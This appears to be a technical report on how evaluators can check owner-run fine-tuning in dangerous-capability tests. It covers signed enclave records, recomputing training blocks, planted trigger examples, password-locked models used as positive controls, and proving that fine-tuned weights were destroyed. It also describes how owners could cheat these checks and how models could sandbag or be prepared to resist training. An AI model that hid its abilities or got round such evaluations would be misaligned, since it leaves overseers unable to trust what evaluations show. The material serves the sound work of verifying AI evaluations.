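Companies that sell fine-tuning have good reason to screen for harmful training jobs, and an evaluator's test of a dangerous ability can look exactly like one. Their screening is also unreliable. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an automated auditor that caught 56.2% of harmful jobs in over 1,400 audits while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A similar screen might block some of an evaluator's runs and allow others. If the owner removed individual examples without saying so, the evaluator would see a low score and not know why.

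For an evaluation, the owner should therefore turn the screening off. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about developers who offer fine-tuning as a trial before they publish a model's weights. These developers typically won't want to restrict the data, because they want to see how people would really misuse the model.

If an owner still refuses some of the data, the evaluator should report the corresponding ability as untested. In the encrypted version, it is harder for the owner to remove examples secretly, because the enclave can count the examples that enter training. The owner also can't read the data to look for real problems, but a short program that both sides have inspected can check the format and length of each example.

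### Which claims can owner-run training support?

| Claim | Is owner-run training enough? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning can give the model a dangerous level of ability | Yes, if the trained model scores highly on secret questions |
| Ordinary prompting underestimates the model | Yes, if training raises the score well above what good prompting achieves |
| People can train the model's safeguards away | Yes, if the owner's run does so |
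| The model lacks the ability | Only if the evaluator has separate reasons to trust the training |
| The model isn't sandbagging | Only if the evaluator has separate reasons to trust the training |
| No attacker could make the model dangerous | No, because the test covers only the recipes and budgets that the owner tried |

The "yes" answers assume that the owner doesn't want a high score. A company that sells hacking tools might want one, and so might a government that hopes to deter its enemies. Such an owner could train on leaked questions or secretly substitute a stronger model, so the evaluator would have to confirm which model it was testing.

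*A friendly company and a safety institute* can reasonably use owner-run training for most tests. The company benefits from the institute's good opinion over many releases, and its staff might report a deliberately bad run. The institute should supply its own questions, agree on the recipe in advance, and either be able to repeat runs or have embedded evaluators watch them. If the demonstrations are hazardous, it should use the encrypted version. A low score would then be useful evidence, though weaker than if the institute had directed the training itself.

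Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) would still want more independence than OpenAI gave its reviewers. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", and that auditors should define the measures and criteria. They propose four levels of assurance, with the best current practice at the first. The top two aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

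*Competing companies* need the encrypted version, since the demonstrations could help the owner improve its products. The evaluator also has an incentive to cheat, because a high score might delay a competitor's release. A grader that marks wrong answers as correct would be as misleading as a sabotaged training run, so a third party should write or inspect the test questions and the grader. The evaluator should treat a low score as inconclusive unless it can check the training independently.

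*Rival states* would get the least from owner-run training. A state that expected its model to score highly could refuse the test or weaken the training, so the evaluator would mostly see low scores. An agreement to limit dangerous abilities depends on showing that a model lacks them, and a low score from the owner's training can't show that. The encrypted version would protect a rival's demonstrations if the hardware stayed secure, but it wouldn't give the owner more reason to train the model well.

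## How can the evaluator check that the promised training was done?

An owner that runs the training may have reasons to do it badly, so an evaluator who gets a low score will want to check the run. There are three separate claims to check:

- The owner started from the right base model.
- It used the agreed data and settings throughout.
- The training was strong enough to bring out an ability that the model has.

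| Check | Right base model | Agreed data and settings | Strong enough training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record from an enclave | Yes | Yes, for every step | No |
| Recomputing parts of the run | Yes | Yes, with some chance of missing a false step | No |
| Planted examples | No | The data only | No |
| Positive controls | No | No | Yes, within limits |

### Attested training

The most direct check is to train inside an enclave that keeps a signed record. Ordinary attestation covers the software in the enclave. A training record also covers the files that the software uses, by listing their hashes. A hash is usually 32 bytes long, and changing a single weight in a file gives a completely different hash. In the running example, the procedure could be:

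1. The owner gives the evaluator the hash of its one-terabyte base model. The two sides agree on the hashes of the training program and settings.
2. The enclave loads the weights, demonstrations and program, computes their hashes, and refuses to start unless they all match.
3. It trains the adapter and hashes the result.
4. It signs a statement that lists all the hashes, using a key that the chip's attestation vouches for.
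5. The evaluator's compartment loads an adapter for the test only if its hash is in the statement.

The adapter's hash can stay inside the enclave. Releasing only a yes or no is safer, because dishonest code could replace a released hash with a 256-bit encryption key.

Hashes of short files need another precaution, because someone could guess the contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning services, prevents this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

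The record shows which file the run started from, but the evaluator also needs to know that this file is the model it wants to test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the code and weights in the evaluation enclave are the same as those used in deployment or training. This is hard if the owner runs its public service outside an enclave, where nobody else can hash the weights.

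An attested record is the strongest evidence available of which data and settings were used, because it covers every step. But its value depends on how well the evaluator knows the training program. If the owner's optimiser is secret, its hash shows only that the same program ran each time, and that program could be ignoring half the demonstrations. A third party that both sides trust could read the code and confirm that the program with that hash trains as promised.

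### Committing first and recomputing later

An owner may prefer to train on its ordinary GPUs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that allows this and uses an enclave only afterwards, to recheck parts of the run.

AFTUNE divides the run into a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. If the model in the running example has 60 layers and trains for 50 steps, blocks of 4 layers by 5 steps give 15 × 10 = 150 blocks. During training, the owner's software saves the numbers at the edges of each block, which are the activations going forward, the gradients coming back, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end. It sends the evaluator a hash of each and keeps the numbers themselves.

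After the run, the evaluator chooses which blocks to check. For each one, an enclave loads the saved inputs, confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results with the saved outputs. The evaluator learns only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret.

The hashes can expose cheating even though the owner computes them. Each block's outputs are the inputs to neighbouring blocks, so the blocks form a chain that leads back to the evaluator's own data and a base-model hash that the owner published before the two sides made their agreement. An owner that cheats must leave a false calculation in at least one block, and it must send the hashes before it knows which blocks the evaluator will pick.

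Jin and colleagues measured the cost on 2,048 training examples:

| Model and training | Block size | Extra training time | Saved data | Time to recheck one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3 14B, all weights | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
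| Qwen3 14B, all weights | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 4 layers, 8 steps | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 s |
| Qwen3 14B, LoRA | 4 layers, 8 steps | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 s |

The experiments mostly used a simpler algorithm than Adam. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the overhead for training all of Llama's weights in blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps rose from 21% to 33%.

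The running example would need more storage. Each demonstration produces 33 megabytes of activations and 33 megabytes of gradients at each edge between groups of layers. With 16 edges, one pass over the 500 demonstrations would require storing about 520 gigabytes. The weights of four layers would take up about 67 gigabytes, but the enclave that Jin and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes of memory. The evaluation would therefore need smaller blocks and probably a larger enclave.

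AFTUNE also assumes that the owner can read the training data. It therefore suits the open version of owner-run training. In the encrypted version, the training already runs in an enclave, so a signed record is simpler.

### How many blocks to check

Suppose 5% of the blocks are false and the evaluator checks 60 at random. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on an honest block, so the chance of catching at least one false block is

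1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance of detecting falsified blocks depends heavily on what fraction of them are false, but hardly on the total number, as long as that is much larger than 60. If an owner falsifies one block out of 1,000, 60 checks will miss it 94% of the time.

Skipping steps is easy to catch because it falsifies every block for those steps. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the owner skips a quarter of the steps, an evaluator who checks 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching it. If the owner instead alters 10% of the model's parameters at one point in the run, the evaluator has to check half the blocks for a 50% chance of catching it.

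Xia and colleagues tried random checks on a real 100-step training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they had falsified three steps. The audit drew 10 steps at random and found a false report on the eighth of these, where the provider's record gave the size of the weight update as zero and recomputation gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

Their system draws most of its checks from steps where the loss or the size of the update looks unusual. In a test on a smaller model with five false steps, random selection needed 37 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. The system needed 12 when the provider had changed the learning rate, but 46 when the provider had skipped updates, because those steps didn't look unusual. An evaluator worried about undertraining should therefore choose its checks at random.

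The evaluator could also repeat the whole run. The computing is cheap, at about $48 for two hours on eight GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, but it is hard to find somewhere to do it. In Xia and colleagues' approach, the auditor sees both the weights and the data. Scher and Thiergart discuss rerunning parts of declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order" between states. If both sides trust an enclave enough to repeat the whole run inside it, they could have done the original training there.

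### Why two honest runs can disagree

Recomputation would be simpler if honest runs always produced identical numbers. They often don't, because computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504, so the 1 disappears. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders. One short calculation gave 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Over thousands of training steps, such differences lead to different weights.

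Proof-of-learning, an early scheme proposed by Jia and colleagues in 2021, dealt with this by tolerating small differences. The trainer saved checkpoints and a record of the data, and a verifier repeated some of the steps and accepted any result that was close enough. Later papers, including one by most of the original authors, showed that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024).

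AFTUNE also accepts small differences when it compares recomputed results. Jin and colleagues found that planting a hidden trigger in a model, or making it give a chosen wrong answer, required changes to the weights orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. This suggests that the accepted differences are too small to hide those attacks. But an owner that wants a low score could instead try to make the training slightly less effective at every step, and the experiments didn't test that.

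Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the differences altogether. Their trainer calculates with extra precision and rounds after each layer. When a number is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the trainer records which way it rounded the number, and the auditor does the same. Two different GPUs then produce exactly the same weights. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer had to save about 20 megabytes of these records per step for GPT-2.

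Xia and colleagues require the auditor to use the same type of GPU and software as the trainer, and they force the GPU to calculate in a fixed order. They exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) similarly concludes that exact comparison works for inference on fixed hardware, but that statistical checks are still necessary where the hardware or software varies.

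Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*Open-1B*, 2026) wrote a library that gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and used it to train a model from scratch. Badash and colleagues instead worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add, then reproduced that arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, so the trainer doesn't have to change anything.

| Method | Largest test | Where the check can run | Cost |
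|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Other types of GPU | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long |
| Fixed order (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | The same type of GPU | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion parameters |
| Reproducible library (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion parameters | Almost any machine | Training takes about 5 times as long |
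| Imitated GPU (Badash and colleagues) | Single matrix multiplications | An ordinary processor | About 50 seconds for one 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication |

Imitating the GPU is still far too slow for the running example, because putting one demonstration through just the 400 adapted matrices would take over 10 hours. The most practical choice is to fix the order of addition and use identical servers. The overhead that Xia and colleagues measured grew with the length of the text and reached 50% at 2,048 tokens, about the length of each demonstration. Their models were also small enough for one GPU. Spreading a model over eight GPUs creates more places where the order can vary, and the software would have to fix it in all of them.

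Cryptography could in theory replace both the enclave and the repeat run. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning. The proofs still require a lot of computation for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The model in the running example is 100,000 times larger.

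### Planted examples

An evaluator that can only ask the trained model questions can still check whether the owner used the evaluator's data. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) does this by hiding a few unusual examples among the ordinary ones. Each has a trigger phrase at the end of the question and an unrelated phrase, called the signature, at the start of the answer. In one mathematics dataset, the trigger named an exercise in a textbook, and the signature was about people preferring chocolate to strawberry. A model trained on these examples learns to produce the signature when a question contains the trigger, which a model not trained on them would almost never do.

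The planted examples usually made up about 0.5% of the data and didn't noticeably harm the model's performance on most tasks. The method also worked on two closed models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave the signature every time after being trained through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service.

Suppose the evaluator plants 20 pairs, each with its own secret answer, and an untrained model has a 1% chance of guessing each one. The chance of getting 10 or more right by luck is

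Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

where the sum runs from k = 10 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. The answers have to differ for this to hold. vTune uses the same signature in all its planted examples, so one lucky guess would be right every time.

But separate answers are harder to teach. In the vTune experiments, a model didn't learn the signature from one or two examples but did from five. If each separate pair also needs five examples, 20 pairs would need 100, a fifth of the evaluator's data. Four pairs with five copies each would take 20 examples, and the chance of guessing all four would still be one in 100 million.

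The pass mark also needs to be high enough to catch an owner that skips part of the data. If there are 20 pairs and the model can learn each from a single example, an owner that trains on a random half of the data will include about 10 of them, so reaching a pass mark of 10 shows only that the owner used around half. If the evaluator requires 18, the same owner passes about once in 5,000 attempts. However, a high pass mark could also fail an honest owner. Most models in the experiments produced the signature over 90% of the time, but Llama 2 7B produced it only 36% of the time on a set of Japanese news summaries.

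An owner that finds the planted examples can train on those alone. GPT-4o failed to find them in most of the datasets but found them in a set of 100 examples with 10 planted. Current models are much stronger, so an evaluator with only 500 demonstrations shouldn't assume the planted ones will stay hidden if the owner can read the data.

Even a perfect result doesn't show that the training was adequate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't confirm how long the provider trained or whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning. On several datasets, the model learned the signature in one pass. Repeating a phrase is probably much easier to learn than a difficult task, so the model could pass this check long before training brings out a hidden ability.

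### Testing whether the training was strong enough

A run can pass all these checks and still follow a recipe too weak to reveal anything. Laboratories address a similar problem with positive controls, which are samples that should test positive if the test works. An evaluator can do the same by running the owner's training pipeline on a model with a known hidden ability, such as a password-locked model.

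The best control would be a copy of the owner's model. Inside the enclave, a program that both sides have read could modify the copy so that it shows a harmless skill, such as a branch of school mathematics, only when given a password. Suppose the copy scores 80% with the password and 10% without it. The owner's pipeline then trains the copy on demonstrations of that skill, using the same recipe as in the real test. If the score without the password rises to 75%, the pipeline has recovered 65 of the 70 missing points. If it rises only to 20%, a low score in the real test is very weak evidence that the model lacks the tested capability.

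The evaluator can also mix a new but learnable skill into the real demonstrations. For example, 50 of the 500 could teach an invented notation that no model has seen. The enclave would test the model on new problems in that notation at several points during training, and the evaluator would compare the learning curve with that of a similar model it had trained itself. If the evaluator's model solved 90 of 100 problems and the owner's solved 40, the difference would be far too large to be chance, since the standard error of each score is at most 5 percentage points. A low learning rate or an early stop would slow the learning of the notation as well as the dangerous task.

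Neither control works if the owner's software can recognise it, because the software could then train properly only for the control. The enclave should run the locked copy and the real model in random order, and the invented examples should look like the real ones. If the software is secret, a third party should check that it doesn't treat the controls differently.

Good controls make a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, if controls cut the chance of bad training from 40% to 5%, the probability that a low-scoring model has the ability would fall from 32% to 13%.

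However, a control only shows that the pipeline can recover abilities hidden about as deeply as the one in the control. Training that undoes a password lock may have little effect on a circuit-broken model. The evaluator should therefore use locks of different strengths and report which the training undid. For reinforcement learning, the evaluator also needs a control in which the model rarely succeeds at first.

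### What the evaluator still can't check

An owner could prepare its base model to resist training on a particular dangerous ability. The signed record would still be correct, the recomputed blocks would still match, and the model would still learn the planted examples. A control made from the same model might reveal general resistance to training, but not resistance limited to that ability.

Jin and colleagues partly address tampering with the base model by having the provider publish the model's hash before making an agreement with any client. This stops the provider from tailoring the model to one client's job. It protects evaluators less, because an owner can predict years ahead that they will test for skills such as hacking and weapons design.

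To rule out this kind of preparation, the evaluator would need evidence of how the owner originally trained the model. Petrie and colleagues think their proposed tamper-proof hardware could plausibly verify that nobody had trained a model to underperform, but they think it would be very difficult to do this without exposing private information. Donaghy and colleagues showed that outsiders can check any step of a model's original training, but they did it by publishing all the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An owner with a confidential model would have to provide similar evidence without publishing any of these.

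## How can the fine-tuned weights be destroyed, and can that be proved?

Once the evaluator has its scores and has checked the run, both sides usually want the fine-tuned model destroyed, because it may be dangerous and may have memorised some of the demonstrations. A thief could use it without further work, and the owner doesn't want a variant of its model in circulation that it can't monitor or withdraw.

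Each side needs proof that the other has not kept the fine-tuned model. An owner might want to keep a model that an expert evaluator has taught to hack, and an evaluator might want to keep it as evidence for an alarming result.

No test can show that a file has no copies, and the 210-megabyte adapter in the running example would fit on any memory card. The two sides can instead establish that only one known program could ever read the weights, that it never sent them out, and that it erased them at the end. They have to arrange this before training starts, because erasing the original doesn't erase copies that already exist elsewhere.

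### What has to be erased

A training run leaves much more behind than the adapter. The sizes below assume 30 runs of 50 steps on eight H200 GPUs.

| Item | Why it matters | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Holds the trained skill | 210 MB per run |
| Merged weights | Nearly a full copy of the owner's model | 1 TB |
| Checkpoints | Repeat the adapter and optimiser state at every saved step | Up to 1.6 TB in total |
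| Gradients and optimiser state | Can reveal the demonstrations | About 1 GB per run |
| Cached activations | Come from the demonstrations and test questions | 2 GB or more per demonstration |
| Logs | Can include error messages and the model's attempts | About 96 MB for 16,000 attempts |
| Demonstrations | Would let the owner repeat the training | 4 MB |
| Backups | May copy any of the above automatically | Varies |
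| GPU memory | Keeps old contents until something overwrites them | 1.1 TB |
| Keys | Unlock the encrypted files | 32 bytes each |

The two sides can shorten this list by not creating some of the items. The program can run the adapter alongside the original weights instead of merging them. A two-hour run can also skip checkpoints if both sides accept that a crash means starting again.

Checking the training adds to the list of data that must be destroyed. Jin and colleagues' system saves activations and gradients so that the evaluator can recheck parts of the run, and the owner must keep them until the evaluator finishes. In the running example, this saved data takes up about 520 gigabytes. Some proposed safeguards would create copies too. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could save snapshots of an AI chip's memory for checking, and those snapshots might contain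 the weights.

### Destroying a key instead of a file

An enclave's main memory needs little attention. The chip destroys the memory key at shutdown, so anything left in the memory chips is unreadable. According to Trask and colleagues, software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. Checkpoints can therefore work like this:

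1. The enclave generates a random key, K, and keeps it in memory.
2. It encrypts each checkpoint with K before writing it to disk.
3. When it needs a checkpoint, it reads the file back and decrypts it in memory.
4. At the end, it overwrites K, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including any forgotten backups.

Overwriting the files themselves is less reliable. A solid-state drive moves data to spread the wear and has spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. In cloud storage, customers usually have no direct access to the drives.

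If the enclave crashes, K disappears along with the checkpoints. When the checkpoints have to survive, the two sides can split the key. The owner generates a random share K₁, the evaluator generates K₂, and both send their shares to the enclave, which computes

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the shares bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. If K₁ is 1011 and K₂ is 0110, K is 1101. Neither share alone reveals anything about K. Since both shares come from outside the enclave, it doesn't have to release any numbers in which malicious code could hide a secret.

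Either side can then make the files unreadable by destroying its own share, whatever the other side has kept, so an evaluator that wants the weights gone doesn't have to trust what the owner says about its backups. The evaluator still has to trust that the enclave never leaked K or the readable weights.

### What NIST requires

NIST, the US standards agency, calls this method cryptographic erase. Its current guidance is the second revision of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). NIST says the revision covers more types of keys, adopts an international standard for erasing them, and clarifies when using keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

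In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommended considering the method under several conditions:

- The system encrypted all the data before storing it.
- The organisation knows where the key is and can erase it.
- It erases every copy of the key.
- If other keys encrypt that key, it can erase those too.

The draft advised against relying on the method if sensitive data might have been on the device before encryption began. It also warned about keys that someone has backed up or left with a third party. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final version has similar conditions, along with a minimum strength of 128 bits and detailed records of each erasure.

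A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. But according to the draft, the protection is only as strong as the weaker of the key and the encryption algorithm. If someone discovered a flaw in the algorithm years later, they could read any encrypted file that had survived. The two sides should therefore delete the encrypted files as well, even though neither can prove it has deleted them all.

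### Snapshots that bring a key back

Cloud operators often save snapshots of disks and virtual machines so that they can restore an earlier state. Doing so could bring back a key that had been destroyed.

A snapshot of the enclave's encrypted main memory is useless once the chip has destroyed the memory key. Feeding old contents back into a running enclave shouldn't work either, because the hardware detects this kind of replay, as Asad and Grunseid explain. Files on disk don't have the same protection. Suppose the enclave saves K in a file that only the same program on the same chip can unlock, which is known as sealing. A dishonest operator could then do the following:

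1. It copies the sealed file.
2. It lets the enclave finish the test, erase K, delete the sealed file and sign a statement that it has done so.
3. It puts the copied file back and restarts the program.
4. The program has no record of the earlier erasure, so it unlocks K and decrypts the checkpoints.

The program would still follow its rules, so the operator wouldn't get the weights directly. But the trained model would exist again, and the operator could keep restarting the program while looking for a flaw. The simplest defence is never to write K to disk. Splitting the key also works, because the evaluator can destroy its share or refuse to send it again.

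### What stays in GPU memory

Destroying the encryption key doesn't erase the weights from a GPU, because its main memory holds them unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Erasing them therefore requires overwriting that memory.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces how Nvidia's driver clears the memory it frees. The driver divides the memory into chunks and signs a command to clear each one. A security processor on the GPU checks the signature, fills the chunk with zeros and reports back. After the last chunk, it also flushes the caches. The machine's operator can't forge these commands but could tamper with the reports, because they pass through unprotected memory. The driver might then treat a chunk as clear when it wasn't.

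Resetting the GPU clears it again. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), shutting down the driver destroys the keys that protect its link to the GPU, and the GPU won't start another secure session until a reset has scrubbed it. Nvidia advises operators to keep the driver running between jobs to avoid doing this by accident, so an evaluation should end with a deliberate reset. It should also clear the memory before cutting the power, because *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) warns that an attacker might preserve a GPU's contents through a reset, for example by cooling the memory.

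Leftover data has already caused a serious leak on other GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read what the previous program had left in the small, fast working memory inside the GPU's compute units. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time, which added up to 181 megabytes while a 7-billion-parameter model answered one question. That was enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, but that program could be under 10 lines long.

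| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and Arm | Both said the flaw didn't affect their devices |
| Apple | It fixed the A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | It released a firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Google found the flaw in some of its GPUs, and it released a fix in December 2023 |
| AMD | It offered an optional protective mode from May 2024, with driver updates continuing through 2025 |

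AMD's response matters most here because AMD also makes data-centre GPUs. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that stops programs from sharing the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. An administrator has to switch this mode on. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same kind of mode for a related flaw that could leak image data. An evaluator using AMD hardware should insist on this mode and check that it is on before sending any demonstrations.

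### What a signed statement can prove

An enclave can combine these steps and produce a record of the destruction:

1. Before training, both sides check the program's fingerprint and confirm that the program can't export weights or keys. The evaluator sends it a random number.
2. After the last test, both sides tell the enclave to finish.
3. The program overwrites the weights, gradients, activations and demonstrations in main memory and GPU memory.
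4. It overwrites K.
5. It signs a short statement in a fixed format, which includes the evaluator's random number so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
6. The GPUs reset and the enclave shuts down.

The proof depends on showing that the weights were created inside the enclave, that only the approved program could read them there, and that the program had no way to send them out before erasing them. If all of this is true, no readable copy exists anywhere. A bug in the program or a successful attack on the chip would invalidate the proof. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and a state that had extracted the chip's signing key could forge the statement.

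The operator can also cut the power before step 5. The weights would probably be unreadable afterwards, but the evaluator would have no statement confirming this and should record the destruction as unconfirmed.

In the open version of owner-run training, the enclave can't provide this evidence because the weights have already been on the owner's ordinary computers. The owner can still fill in a certificate of sanitisation for each storage device, as NIST recommends, recording the device, the erasure method and the people who checked the result. The certificate is a reasonable safeguard when a false one could lead to a lawsuit, but it would do little to reassure a hostile state.

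An owner might instead ask to keep the trained model and remove only what it learned from the evaluator's data, a process called machine unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a method that uses training logs to prove that a model's updates didn't involve the deleted data. The owner can forge this proof because it controls the logs and can alter individual steps without retraining. Enclaves and cryptographic proofs could make forgery harder, but destroying the adapter is simpler and leaves the original model untouched.

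### Filling the memory with random data

If the evaluator doesn't trust the chip's signatures, it can use a proof of secure erasure, which relies on the size of the device's memory instead. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed this method in 2010 for small embedded devices. The evaluator sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. The device must then send the data back, or return a checksum that it can't start computing until the last piece arrives. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for anything else.

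The evaluator doesn't need to know what was in the memory before, which is useful when the model is secret. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a more ambitious technique, *memory attestation*, which lets a verifier check what a device's memory currently holds. In one version, the device reads its memory in an unpredictable order and computes a checksum. The evaluator would have to know what the memory should contain to verify the checksum.

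Filling the eight H200s with random data over a 100-gigabit connection would take about 90 seconds. If the server also had 2 terabytes of main memory and 30 terabytes of disks, filling everything would take about 45 minutes. It is difficult to fill almost every part of the machine, but this is necessary because the adapter needs only 0.02% of the GPU memory, and the demonstrations could fit in the small chips that store a server's firmware. If the evaluator asked for randomly chosen pieces of the data instead of a checksum, it would need about 16,000 pieces for a 95% chance of noticing a gap the size of the adapter.

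A dishonest device could also pass the random data to another computer and ask it for the answers. Most protocols assume that the device can't get outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols with a weaker assumption, that communication with the other computer is relatively slow. Timing can then expose the help, because if the other computer is 10 kilometres away, the round trip adds 67 microseconds to each answer even at the speed of light.

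These proofs cover only one machine. The owner could have copied the adapter to another computer beforehand, in less than a fiftieth of a second over the same connection. A proof of erasure is therefore useful only if both sides have guarded the server since before training began. The proof does not rely on the manufacturer's keys, but inspectors would still need to look for hidden memory. They could also remove and destroy the disks. The NIST draft lists melting and burning among the suitable methods, and limits shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive data.

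### Why the data has to go too

Destroying the adapter achieves little if the owner still has the demonstrations. At the prices assumed earlier, the owner could repeat a two-hour training run for about $48. It might not need the full set, since Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden ability with a single good demonstration. The enclave should also erase the successful attempts the model produced during reinforcement learning, because the owner could use them as new demonstrations.

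In a sealed test, the owner's staff never see this material, but in the open version of owner-run training they have already read it, and deleting the files won't make them forget it. Even a sealed test shows the owner that the model can learn the skill, and a company with its own experts could write new demonstrations. Destruction therefore protects best against thieves and against an evaluator that might otherwise leave with a copy of the weights, but it can only slow down an owner determined to recreate the model.

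Governments may not be free to delete everything. The NIST draft advises consulting the officials responsible for records and privacy before erasing anything, because US agencies can destroy federal records only through set procedures. Before training, the two sides should agree on which items count as records. Scores, settings and signed statements are much safer to keep than weights.

### Deleting at once or keeping the weights for a dispute

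Suppose the trained model scores 430 out of 500 on a hacking test, and the owner says the grader was faulty. If the adapter has been destroyed, nobody can query the trained model again to check. Instead of destroying the adapter immediately, the two sides could keep it encrypted for 90 days, with the key K split between them.

| | Delete at once | Keep under two shares for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
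| How to recheck a disputed result | Train the model again | Both sides send their shares to a new enclave, which runs the extra tests |
| What either side can do alone | Nothing | Destroy the adapter early by destroying its share |
| Main danger | The new model may behave differently | An attacker has more time to find the shares or a flaw in the enclave |

Each side enforces the expiry date by destroying its own share on the agreed day, and it is enough if only one of them does so. The expiry date therefore doesn't depend on the machine's clock, which its operator might be able to change.

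This also means that either side can destroy the evidence early if it dislikes the result. The owner can also block a recheck by withholding the original weights, since the adapter is useless without them. To prevent either side from destroying the evidence alone, the two sides could give a third share to an arbitrator and design the key so that any two of the three shares can rebuild it. But then neither side could guarantee the evidence's destruction, because the other side and the arbitrator could still open the file. The two sides could instead agree that whoever prevents a recheck loses the dispute.

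Retraining the adapter if it is needed again is often better than keeping it. If the software and hardware make runs exactly repeatable, the two sides can delete the adapter at once and recreate it later, as long as the owner keeps its base model and software and the evaluator keeps its demonstrations. If runs are not exactly repeatable, a second run can still show whether the model has the ability, but it may not explain a strange answer from the first.

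Sealed storage is more useful for long reinforcement learning runs, which are expensive to repeat, and for results that depend on how one particular version of the model behaved. Even then, the owner and evaluator need to keep only the adapters that produced the disputed scores. They should agree on the rules before the test, because once they know the result, one of them may want the evidence destroyed.
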